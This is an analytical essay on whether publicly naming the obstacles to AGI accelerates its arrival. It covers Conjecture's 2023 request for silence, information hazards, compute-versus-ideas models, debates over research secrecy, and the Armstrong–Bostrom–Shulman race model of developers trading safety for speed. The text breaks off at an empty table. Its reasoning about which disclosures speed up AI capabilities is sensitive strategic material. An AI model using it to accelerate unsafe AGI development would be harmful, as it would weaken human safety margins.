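# Does publicly discussing the obstacles to AGI speed up or slow down its arrival?

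## The request not to name the obstacles to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some people who study its risks fear that the companies will succeed before anyone knows how to control it. These people disagree about how openly to discuss the obstacles to AGI, which are the abilities current AI lacks and the undiscovered methods that researchers think AGI requires. A public list of obstacles helps outsiders judge how far off AGI is. It might also help developers decide what to work on next, so some people ask others not to write one.

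Conjecture, an AI company in London, made the request in *AGI in sight*, published on 18 February 2023. The company believed that humanity had entered the "end-game for AGI" and was losing. It wrote that five years earlier it would have seen many obstacles, but that researchers had since built capable agents, good models for images and speech, robots that learned from data, and systems that beat people at almost any task with a defined benchmark. Conjecture could think of no remaining obstacle that it expected to last more than six months once people worked on removing it. It asked readers with a technical understanding of AI whether they believed any major obstacles were left. Those who did should say so in the comments, "but please do not state what those obstacles are."

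Conjecture had launched publicly the previous April as a startup for alignment research, which is work to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend (Conjecture, 2022). Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, and most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a collective that trained and released open language models. It was a for-profit company backed by venture capital. It planned to train and study advanced models while staying out of capabilities research, meaning work to make AI systems able to do more. It also planned to publish little, under a "non-disclosure-by-default" policy that required an internal review before anything was published.

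Conjecture feared that the race to AGI would end before the safety work was done. It saw a "significant probability" of AGI in less than five years. It wrote that nobody knew how to make language models truthful, how large models reached their decisions, or what the next ones would be able to do. It also knew of no major laboratory that had helped to slow the race down.

It gave no argument for the request, though readers can infer one from the six-month claim. Conjecture counts the six months from when somebody begins to work on an obstacle. If every obstacle falls within six months of serious effort, then much of the delay in reaching AGI comes from nobody having started on the right problem, and a stranger who points to that problem may prompt someone to start. The request makes less sense to someone who expects the obstacles to take decades of work, since starting a few months earlier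 would make little difference.

### How readers took it

Conjecture posted the same text on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Many of the readers who commented on *AGI in sight* there complied with the request. One answered with little more than a yes, then commented only on the research tastes of the machine-learning field. Another promised to respect the request but offered to bet that asking ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences would turn up more than ten well-defined obstacles. If that reader was right, the information Conjecture wanted kept quiet was already easy to get from machine-learning researchers.

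A reader who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, and had stopped out of worry about alignment, knew of at least one obstacle. The reader had mixed feelings about withholding it and doubted that discussing it would draw more people to work on it, but withheld it anyway. They later named it because someone else had published a long post on the subject and secrecy no longer had any point. The obstacle concerned agency, roughly a system's ability to pursue goals through its own actions.

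Others proposed compromises. One person suggested saying how much time the obstacles would add without naming them, and estimated a total of about three years. Readers could compare such estimates but couldn't check them without knowing the reasons. Another person, who expected AGI in about four years and hoped to be wrong, asked people to send their obstacles by private message and promised never to use them for capabilities work.

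Some of the objections were about how people should argue. One reader wrote that making such a request without a strong case creates an "unhealthy epistemic environment" where people cannot examine each other's reasons. The same reader pointed out that Conjecture had urged people elsewhere in the post to ask questions and not to trust blindly. Conjecture had also written that silence benefits those who mislead others in private. This reader didn't name any obstacles either. They were tempted to write a full reply, but wanted to think it over and talk to friends first because others had implied that the material was dangerous. A few readers ignored the request. One described a plan for building AGI and listed three obstacles to it: creating a very large set of test tasks covering all the senses, getting the computing power to train each candidate system, and doing the work of building the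 framework.

One reader disputed the six-month figure without naming any obstacles, by looking at how long past projects had taken. By this reader's count, DeepMind needed at least a year and a half to bring AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, to the level of a human professional, and at least three years for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI needed at least two and a half years for a program that played the video game Dota 2. These were large, well-funded teams working on narrow problems that suited their methods, and they still took three to six times as long as Conjecture allowed. The reader conceded that research had become faster since and that none of these projects had its whole organisation working on it. Even so, the comparison counts against Conjecture's claim, because overcoming an obstacle to general intelligence is unlikely to be easier than mastering a board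 game.

### Information hazards and exfohazards

Conjecture was worried about what is usually called an information hazard, or infohazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Information Hazards* (2011). Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* quotes his definition of it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The information has to be true, so a mistaken list of obstacles is not an information hazard. And because the hazard is a risk, it can exist even if no harm ever follows.

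Two of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to naming obstacles. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a fact that is already available makes others more likely to act on it. Naming an obstacle could therefore carry some risk even if developers already know about it. A laboratory may know of forty problems and be working on five, and a public argument that one of the others matters most could change which problems it works on.

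People use "infohazard" in two senses, which causes some confusion. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) distinguishes information that harms the person who hears it from information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, wanted a separate word for the second kind. In his July 2022 post *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, he first leaned towards "sociohazard", then preferred a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", which his mind kept turning into "exfohazard". This last word caught on, at least on the forums. It means information that is safe for its holder to know but harmful if it gets out. *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* defines it more briefly as "information that should not be leaked".

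Conjecture's policy shows what the company had in mind by such information some months before it made its request. It cared about whatever would "accelerate AGI timelines", a timeline being a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It gave five examples of what staff should presume to be hazardous:

- code that trains networks faster;
- a new technique that does so;
- a specific new theory that leads to such techniques;
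- the fact that Conjecture has used a technique already in the published literature to train networks faster;
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, and Conjecture justified them in similar terms, saying that they attract attention to the ideas. But all five concern some way of making AI better, and none is simply a statement that AI is bad at something. The February 2023 request therefore went beyond the company's own written rules by covering information that contains no method.

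The policy also includes a calculation of how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each of *n* people keeps it with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. For thirty people who are each 99% reliable, Conjecture put this at 74%. At 95% reliability it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The company concluded that it should not tell every employee everything. The odds are worse on a public forum. If a thousand people each notice the same obstacle, and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them stay quiet is less than one in twenty thousand. Real people do not act independently, and a shared norm may make silence more likely than this, but the norm would have to be very strong and would also have to bind people who have never heard of it.

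### Naming, diagnosis and fix

"Discussing an obstacle" can mean saying that a problem exists (naming), why it exists (diagnosis), or how to solve it (fix). These three levels of disclosure help a developer by very different amounts. Continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after deployment, is a convenient example.

Naming the obstacle means saying that the language models of 2023 did not learn on the job. A user could correct a mistake on Monday and see it again in a new conversation on Tuesday. Anyone who used the models for a week could notice this without technical knowledge.

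A diagnosis explains the mechanism behind a problem. For example, a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large number of adjustable values, and the same weights serve many different skills. Further training on new material changes weights that the old skills depend on, so the network gets worse at things it used to do well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Someone who knows the mechanism can stop looking for the cause in the wrong place and can guess that a good solution will somehow protect the old skills while the new ones form.

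A fix is a procedure that an engineer could run. It specifies which weights to change, how much of the old material to mix in with the new, how often to update, and what to test afterwards. Publishing it saves others the whole search for a fix.

How soon an obstacle is solved depends on when people start work on it and how long the work takes. Naming the obstacle can make people start sooner. Diagnosing it can also shorten the work, and providing a complete fix removes most of the work. These categories overlap, since a precise enough diagnosis sometimes gives the fix away. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, found a similar division in its review of writing on information hazards, much of which concerns biology. That writing distinguishes "conceptual ideas", which a careless or malicious person might not have had alone, from "implementation details",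 which such a person needs in order to act. Some of that writing also warns against assuming that the idea is always the harmless part, because the hard step may be seeing that something could work in principle, with the rest comparatively easy.

### Three separate questions

Much of the quarrel over Conjecture's request comes from running together three questions that have separate answers.

Whether naming an obstacle speeds up progress is a factual question. The relevant measure is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier AGI arrives because of a disclosure than it would have without it. Suppose a laboratory would have started work on an obstacle in March, but a public essay leads it to start in January. The essay then brings AGI forward by at most two months, and not at all if another obstacle takes longer to clear.

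Conjecture thought faster progress toward AGI was bad, but many people want AGI sooner, and Conjecture listed arguments for this view that it had met repeatedly. Some people see little danger and want the technology's benefits as soon as possible. Others worry about safety but still prefer an early date, because stronger AI could help with safety work or because researchers would have longer to study AGI before less careful groups had it. Another argument concerns an "overhang", the field's term for unused potential that somebody could exploit quickly later. On this argument, an AGI built ten years from now would have far more computing power available, so its rise might be more sudden and harder to control. Still others want their own country or company to build AGI before a worse one does.

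If the people who know most about the obstacles to AGI don't share what they know, forecasters and governments have less information to work with, and alignment researchers may prepare for the wrong kind of system. Silence has these drawbacks whether or not naming the obstacles would speed up AGI.

Whether naming obstacles speeds up AGI, whether faster progress would be harmful, and whether people should stay silent are separate questions. Someone may believe that naming obstacles speeds up AGI considerably and publish a list for that reason. Someone else may dread AGI but publish a list anyway, believing that the laboratories already know everything on it. The case for silence requires that naming obstacles speeds up progress by some real amount, that the speedup does harm, and that the harm outweighs what everyone else loses by not knowing the obstacles.

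When Conjecture wrote in early 2023, a public list of obstacles could speed up AGI only if human researchers read it and acted on it. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research, so the effort that starts Conjecture's six-month clock is now easier to supply. If the shorter forecasts are right, a disclosure can also save less time, because less time remains. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Conjecture's five-year window runs until February 2028.

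## Arguments for and against naming obstacles

Conjecture gave no reason for its request, but one reader of the post thought the reason was obvious: "If you're wrong, why talk? If you're right, you're accelerating the end." Another reader agreed, adding that a person who cannot save their family should at least not help kill them.

This dilemma leaves out several possibilities. People who are wrong about an obstacle can gain from talking about it, because they usually don't know they are wrong and may find out only by publishing their reasoning and letting others criticize it. Until then, they expect AGI later than they should and may plan badly. People who are right speed nothing up if developers already know about the obstacle, never hear the claim or don't believe it, or if something else holds AGI back for longer. Even a disclosure that does speed up AGI may still be worth making. One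 reader in the same discussion thought that talking about the obstacles they had in mind would make misuse of AI easier to deal with. Another pointed out that knowing the obstacles would help people estimate how much time was left and what limitations the first AGI would have.

A narrower argument for silence still holds. Someone should keep quiet about a real obstacle if developers have missed it, would act on it once told, and are not held up by anything else, and if other people would not benefit enough from hearing about it to justify telling them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often all of these conditions are met at once.

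### How a list could help developers

A reader of Conjecture's post tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the request. Suppose developers must overcome every obstacle in a limited set to build AGI. Someone who can think of only a few will work on those and find the others along the way. A group whose members share their lists can start on more of them at once.

Researchers who pool their lists of obstacles can identify far more than one researcher working alone. Suppose each researcher notices each obstacle independently with probability 0.4. One researcher then sees 40% of the obstacles on average. The chance that five researchers all miss a given obstacle is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so together they see about 92% on average. The gap is wider for seeing every obstacle, which matters because developers must clear them all. If there are ten obstacles, one researcher has about a one in ten thousand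 chance of seeing all ten, while the group of five has a 45% chance.

But a large laboratory already pools its researchers' lists in private. If twenty researchers each have an independent 40% chance of noticing an obstacle, the chance that they all miss it is less than 1 in 27,000, so an outsider's list adds almost nothing. In practice, researchers read the same papers and tend to miss the same things. Suppose each researcher has an 80% chance of noticing each of half the obstacles, and nobody notices the other half. Each researcher still notices 40% on average, but five together notice only about 50%, and five hundred would do no better. In that case, a list helps only if it comes from somebody who thinks differently from the rest of the field.

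Naming obstacles might also help with problems that developers have half noticed. When a reader asked whether anyone trying to build AGI would run into the obstacles anyway, the reply was that "people are often unaware of what they're repeatedly running into". An engineer may see a model make the same mistake every week and each time blame the wording of the instructions and patch it. Once somebody describes and names the pattern, a manager can assign people to it and a team can build a test for it.

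A list of obstacles could also be an attention hazard by shifting developers' effort among problems they already know about. One reader of Conjecture's post thought machine-learning researchers have a very specific taste in problems, so the papers that attract the most attention often don't make progress on bottlenecks. If so, a list could redirect effort toward the bottlenecks, but the same taste would also lead researchers to ignore an argument for working on something unfashionable.

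Finally, a list could attract people and money from outside the field. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in 2024 that research in general affects where the market invests, as well as what other researchers do with it. Habryka thought the danger came largely from strong short-term incentives to build more capable AI, so making AI more profitable could be harmful in itself. A list of obstacles could either encourage or discourage investment. An investor may be encouraged to read that only continual learning is missing, but a list of fifteen unsolved problems would probably put the same investor off.

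### When a list saves time

How much time a public list of obstacles saves depends on when developers would otherwise have noticed the missing one and on what other unfinished work would still delay them. Suppose AGI requires overcoming four obstacles, each taking 12 months, and a laboratory can work on all four in parallel but knows of only three. If it notices the fourth at month 12, it finishes at month 24. With a public list at the start, it would finish at month 12.

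Suppose AGI arrives once the computers it needs are ready and every obstacle has been solved. Naming an obstacle makes work on it start sooner, but this brings AGI forward only if that obstacle would otherwise have been solved last, after the computers were ready.

| Situation | Finish without the list | Finish with the list | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory would notice the fourth obstacle at month 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
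| Laboratory would notice it at month 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Would notice at month 12; computers take 18 months | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Would notice at month 12; computers take 24 months | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Would notice at month 12; only three teams, one per obstacle | 24 | 24 | 0 |

In the last row, the laboratory can no longer work on every obstacle at once. It has three teams, and each stays on one obstacle until it is solved, so no team can start on the fourth until month 12, whether or not anyone has named it. A list of obstacles therefore saves time only if the developer has spare capacity or the list attracts people and money.

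The example also assumes that a named obstacle gets its full 12 months of useful work. One reader of Conjecture's post saw several large obstacles remaining and could not say how long they would last. The reader thought a vast effort would eventually solve them, perhaps as soon as the following week, but would also have expected clever researchers to have solved them by 2020.

### Whether developers would find the obstacles anyway

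If developers will soon run into every obstacle by themselves, a list saves them very little work. The reader who offered to bet that ten conference authors could name more than ten obstacles was making this point, and the pooling formula supports it, since ten independent researchers who each see 40% of the obstacles would together see more than 99%. Another reader partly disagreed, arguing that most machine-learning researchers work too close to their own problem to see how near AGI is. This reader thought they would be right about the bottlenecks but wrong about how fast the field would get through them, and so still accepted that the obstacles are common knowledge.

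Three days before its request, Conjecture had published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which answered a similar argument. Some alignment researchers held that it matters little if their work improves AI, because others would soon do the same work. Conjecture replied that research is not an efficient market. Few people worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they had felt little commercial pressure, so something obvious to one person might not be obvious to the others. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training models to do it, which made the models considerably more capable.

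The example shows that the people who would benefit most from a useful idea can fail to notice it. But chain-of-thought prompting is a fix, which anyone could try in a minute. The obstacle, that language models reasoned badly, was already well known. Conjecture's remark about weak commercial pressure is also out of date, because laboratories now compete so hard that they keep even the size of their training runs secret. And one commenter on LessWrong, who said they were not an insider, understood that Conjecture's staff had come up with chain-of-thought prompting and kept it quiet, fairly shortly before other people's papers described it. If that is right, their silence delayed the idea's spread very little.

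Conjecture also argued that a small step taken slightly early can have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research runs out. This is true of the level of capability, but the date matters more here. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every six months, and a published idea raises it once by 5%. Capability then stays about 13 days ahead of where it would have been, however long the growth continues. A disclosure has a larger effect if it raises the rate of growth. With five years to go, a 5% higher rate would bring AGI forward by nearly three months. Conjecture further argued that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher reasons in the same way, and this holds for the date too. A hundred different 5% improvements would bring AGI forward by about three and a half years, provided that nobody else would have found any of them.

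Some evidence suggests that developers can be slow to adopt an idea even after it has publicly succeeded. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist compared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, how fast different companies' models had improved on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. The usual explanation is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, but nostalgebraist asked whether it could instead be the same speed-up from reasoning models, arriving a year later. The data are sparse and noisy, and the two explanations may both be partly right. If nostalgebraist's is right, a well-funded competitor needed about a year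 to match something it could see working in a rival's product. A detailed account of the method might have shortened that time by months, but just saying that models reasoned badly would not have shortened it.

### Whether anyone is listening

One reader of Conjecture's post pointed out that LessWrong is open to the whole internet. Another replied that academics and engineers generally don't read it, because its writers don't follow the formats that count in academia and seldom offer engineers anything they can use. A third thought that people were taking "do no harm" too far, but agreed that LessWrong would be the wrong place to discuss a bottleneck that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had missed.

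Some employees of the leading laboratories read the forum and write for it, and an idea needs only one reader in the right job, so the claim that engineers don't read the forum is a weak defence of publishing there. It is harder to convince those readers. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that it is very hard to convince people of an idea about AI without a reputation for being right, because everyone has their own agenda and there are too many ideas to follow up. People therefore learn to ignore any idea that lacks strong experimental evidence or the backing of a respected researcher. Gao thinks the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct.

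The risk of naming an obstacle therefore depends heavily on who names it. Another commenter on LessWrong expected that somebody had already proposed any major new method AGI might still need, but that the idea hadn't caught on. A random person who names the right method is probably doing no harm, because random people make such claims constantly and nobody listens. Naming it might do harm if the speaker were a leader of the field giving a keynote at a major conference, controlled research funding, published code that others could run at once, or explained things unusually well.

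Developers behave as though some information helps their rivals. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has commercial reasons to be cautious, and readers cannot judge whether the redacted information would have helped rivals. But it came from inside a leading laboratory, so rivals would have had good reason to believe it, and they would give much less weight to an outsider's list of things that AI does badly.

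### Whether ideas or computing power limit progress

Some people think that naming obstacles makes little difference because developers already have more ideas than they can use. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, holds that laboratories fail to act on ideas they already have. If so, naming another obstacle changes nothing. But a laboratory with many ideas and poor judgement about them might still benefit a good deal from a convincing public argument about which obstacle matters most.

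Anthropic's recent account of its own progress seems at first to suggest the opposite. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. On the same day Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. IT之家's Chinese-language news report of the remarks, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that McCandlish expected progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

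If algorithms drive progress, then ideas matter, and hints about where to look for them might matter too. But Kaplan also called compute, or computing power, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An Anthropic policy paper urging democracies to keep their lead in compute calls it "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Kaplan's two claims are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. A laboratory can therefore get most of its gains from algorithms and still lack the compute to test all its ideas.

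*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes this dependence with a simple formula, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Karthik Tadepalli took the formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and treats it as one possible model. Adding more of one input helps less and less unless the other grows too. Suppose a very good public list of obstacles made research labour 10% more productive, which is a generous assumption. Software progress would then speed up by about 5%, and a year's progress would take about 18 fewer days. To double the pace through labour alone, a laboratory would need about three and a half times as much of it.

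The formula may understate the value of information, since a good diagnosis would also save compute by sparing a laboratory some failed experiments. A diagnosis that made both labour and compute 10% more productive would speed up software progress by the full 10%. Naming an obstacle without diagnosing it saves much less compute, because it rules out few experiments.

Others find similar limits on what one input can do. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up of engineering work at one leading company at 1.6 times, but the resulting speed-up of AI progress at only 1.15 or 1.2 times, because engineering is only part of research labour, which is itself only one input to better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, went further and modelled algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. If progress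 worked that way, naming an obstacle would barely change when AGI arrives. But they assumed this link in order to make forecasts, and their model rules out runaway progress from software alone by assumption, so it cannot show whether ideas matter independently of compute.

Some ideas also work only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Someone with a small budget could test the design, see almost no benefit and drop it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a real case. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the model's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest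 Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek achieved this with better algorithms, but the ideas that helped most work best at scale. Outsiders can therefore notice an obstacle on a small budget, but often cannot show that they have found the way past it.

Who could use a disclosure depends partly on how much compute AGI requires. If only a few enormous computing centres could turn ideas into AGI, governments could monitor those centres and let the ideas circulate. backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) attributes this reasoning to Plan A, a proposed framework for international agreement, and worries that Anthropic's figures undermine it, because if frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored groups may soon have enough. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, and that its most capable ones may have used more. Either way, the worry applies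 mainly to published methods, since a group that learns only that a problem exists still has to find the fix and pay for the experiments.

### Publishing nothing

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, made the most sweeping case for silence in 2024. Leake argued that nearly all ideas and research about AI could do harm if they spread, and that people should share them only in private with alignment researchers they trust. In Leake's view, the people trying to build superintelligence far outnumber those trying to make it safe, have far more money, and can use almost anything alignment researchers discover, including ways to understand a model's inner workings. Leake would therefore publish only work that helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, which rules out all but very little.

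Leake answered the objection that an idea is already public by saying that publicity is a matter of degree, so if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should help it get to 87%. Leake also argued that labelling an idea as dangerous still tells people which ideas are powerful, and that a small effect in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. When asked where to share research safely, Leake admitted that no suitable system existed and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves, or do something else if they couldn't. In later comments, Leake described a more modest aim of getting people to weigh the effects of publishing, which many do by default.

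The point about degrees of publicity is sound and applies equally to lists of obstacles and to research. Leake's dismissal of small effects is harder to accept. If a disclosure speeds up AGI by an hour and alignment research by a month, the direction of its net effect depends on the size of each. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so on their definition the classification of an essay about obstacles would hardly matter. However, they were designing a rule to limit what companies do with their computers, and leaving essays out of such a rule doesn't imply that essays never matter.

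One of Leake's critics used rough numbers to argue that silence could slow safety research more than capabilities research. More than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capabilities as on safety, so if equally able safety researchers all switched to capabilities, they would speed that work up by less than 10%. If they instead stopped publishing, their own work might slow by half. For illustration, if alignment needs five more years and AGI is six years away, complete silence might delay AGI to 6.6 years at most, while alignment would take ten. Alignment would then be solved more than three years after AGI arrived, instead of one year before.

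The comparison assumes that safety researchers contribute no more to capabilities by accident than they could on purpose. Another commenter objected that safety research can help capabilities disproportionately, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a popular product. Leake's critic doubted the example, and alignment researchers still dispute how much the method sped up capabilities. Leake's case is stronger for working methods like this one than for obstacles, because naming an obstacle doesn't provide a method for overcoming it.

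Beren Millidge, a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, argued against most secrecy of this kind. Millidge accepted that some information is dangerous but thought alignment researchers kept far too much to themselves. In Millidge's view, they assumed that a lone genius would solve the problem, whereas nearly every scientific field advances through many people building on each other's work. Millidge gave the example of 2012, the year the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning. If only the experts of that year had been allowed to know about advances in machine learning, almost everyone who has contributed since would have stayed outside the field.

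Millidge argues that secrecy also damages researchers' judgement. Researchers who show their work to nobody get no criticism and tend to overrate how new and powerful it is. Sharing only with trusted insiders doesn't solve this, because requests for feedback would swamp them and most of the insights a young field needs will come from outsiders. Meanwhile, capabilities researchers share freely and get quick feedback from experiments, so secrecy puts alignment researchers, who are fewer, at a further disadvantage.

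A person who believes they alone have spotted an obstacle is probably wrong about being alone, and staying silent keeps them from finding out. One commenter replied that solving alignment is more like a single engineering project than a field of science, and small groups do finish large engineering projects. Another thought that secrecy, though inefficient, might be the only advantage a small community has over a much larger competitor.

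### Shannon and the transistor

Millidge's critics objected most strongly to the claim that individuals rarely matter. They cited Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, and asked whether anyone else would soon have made the same discoveries if he had stayed silent. Similarly, the harm done by naming an obstacle depends on whether someone else would soon have named it.

Shannon's defender in the debate compared information theory with the transistor, another Bell Labs invention. Several groups were working towards the transistor because engineers could see that they needed something like it, so if its inventors had stopped work, others would have invented it before long. Shannon's central idea was that every communication channel has a capacity measurable in bits, every message source has a measurable information content, and a source whose content is below a channel's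 capacity can be sent through it with as few errors as one likes. Before Shannon, most engineers assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of equipment. They didn't see a problem to solve, so nobody else was close to Shannon's idea.

Sceptics pointed out that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, when Shannon was twelve. Telegraph operators could repair a garbled message by guessing from context, but a single error can ruin an encrypted one. Shannon worked on cryptography during the Second World War and may have been among the first hundred people to face that difficulty. The sceptics argued that others would have followed quickly once digital computers made it practical to use error-correcting codes, which add a few extra bits to a message so that the receiver can detect and repair mistakes. Shannon's defender replied that nobody independently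 found an efficient code in the years that followed. Richard Hamming found one, but he shared an office with Shannon.

One sceptic then argued that even a delay would hardly have mattered. Hamming's code uses seven bits to send a four-bit message, while a cruder scheme that anyone might have thought of uses ten. The sceptic called this 30% saving negligible because the cost of a transistor halves every two or three years. But at that rate, the saving equals 12 to 18 months of progress. That may be trivial in the history of telephones, but it would seem enormous to someone who expects AGI in three years.

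Shannon's defender has the stronger argument, though the absence of rival discoveries is only indirect evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The two sides nearly agreed that the cases differ in whether people could already see the problem clearly enough to describe it to others. Pointing out a problem adds almost nothing when they can, as with the transistor, but may be most of the discovery when nobody sees the problem.

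AI developers have overlooked at least one obstacle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that developers had long known that the settings of a training run matter and had kept them close to the best values, with one exception that they corrected only in 2022. They had followed a rule known as Kaplan scaling, which led them to devote too much of their computing budgets to model size and too little to training text. Anyone who had convincingly pointed this out in 2020 would have named an obstacle and revealed most of the fix.

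Obstacles of this kind are hard to recognise in advance, and people who think they have found one are often mistaken. People also tend to disbelieve a correct claim that contradicts what the whole field believes, which limits the harm until the evidence for it is strong. Developers have wanted to solve most of the items on a typical list for years, such as poor memory, unreliability or the inability to learn on the job, so these items resemble the transistor much more than information theory.

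### When public doubt slows progress

Talk about obstacles can also delay AGI. An investor who reads that language models lack something essential may put money elsewhere, and a talented student may choose another field. A mistaken claim can also waste developers' effort. In the example with four obstacles, a team that spends six months on an obstacle that doesn't exist finishes its real task six months late, which delays AGI by six months if everything else is ready. This gives one answer to the question "if you're wrong, why talk?", since somebody who wants delay might get it by being sincerely and persuasively wrong. But inventing obstacles on purpose would mislead governments and safety researchers as well as developers, and would ruin the credibility of anyone caught doing it.

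In late 2024, many people publicly doubted that developers could keep improving their models by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. This had been developers' main method for years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how headlines declared scaling dead that autumn, and how OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 the following February disappointed many people and strengthened doubts inside the companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was as well placed as almost anyone to make developers or investors listen. He said that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end", as the newsletter Understanding AI reported at the time.

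Progress did not slow down. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. Public doubt cannot have started the move to those models, because OpenAI released its first one in September 2024, before the headlines. Doubt may have sped up the move by persuading other companies to shift money out of pretraining, but the timing alone cannot show that. The obstacle was at least partly real, but developers already had a way around it when the public heard of it. Public doubt might reduce investment more when developers have no way around an obstacle.

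## Mathematical models of openness and races

AGI developers compete, so information can change what they do even if they learn nothing from it about building AI. A laboratory that learns a rival is close behind may skip safety tests it would otherwise have run. Game theorists study this with models of races in which each competitor has to balance speed against safety.

### Racing to the precipice

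*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

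A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the two teams. At an enmity of 1, it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ widely, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, for three cases: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

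If two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2 know nothing about capabilities, each expects to win half the time. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also run a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain is slightly smaller than the loss, so both teams stay fully safe.

A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. With a capability of 1.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.75. With a capability of 0.4, it chooses 0.2, because it will probably lose anyway and its low safety does harm only if it wins. With *n* teams, it divides its capability by 1 + enmity × (*n* − 1), up to the limit of full safety.

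When both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them determines how much safety the leader can keep and still win. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader chose full safety, it would score 0.5, and the weaker team could beat that with a safety just under 0.7. The leader would then cut its own safety, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the weaker team had no safety left to give up. At that point the leader's safety is 0.3, the size of the gap. At a lower enmity the weaker team gives up sooner, and the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity. The leader wins with a 70% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 25% if it had known only its own capability. But if the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.6, the leader could win with full safety, whereas it would have accepted a 5% risk if it had known only its own capability.

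Averaged over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams, the formulas yield these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
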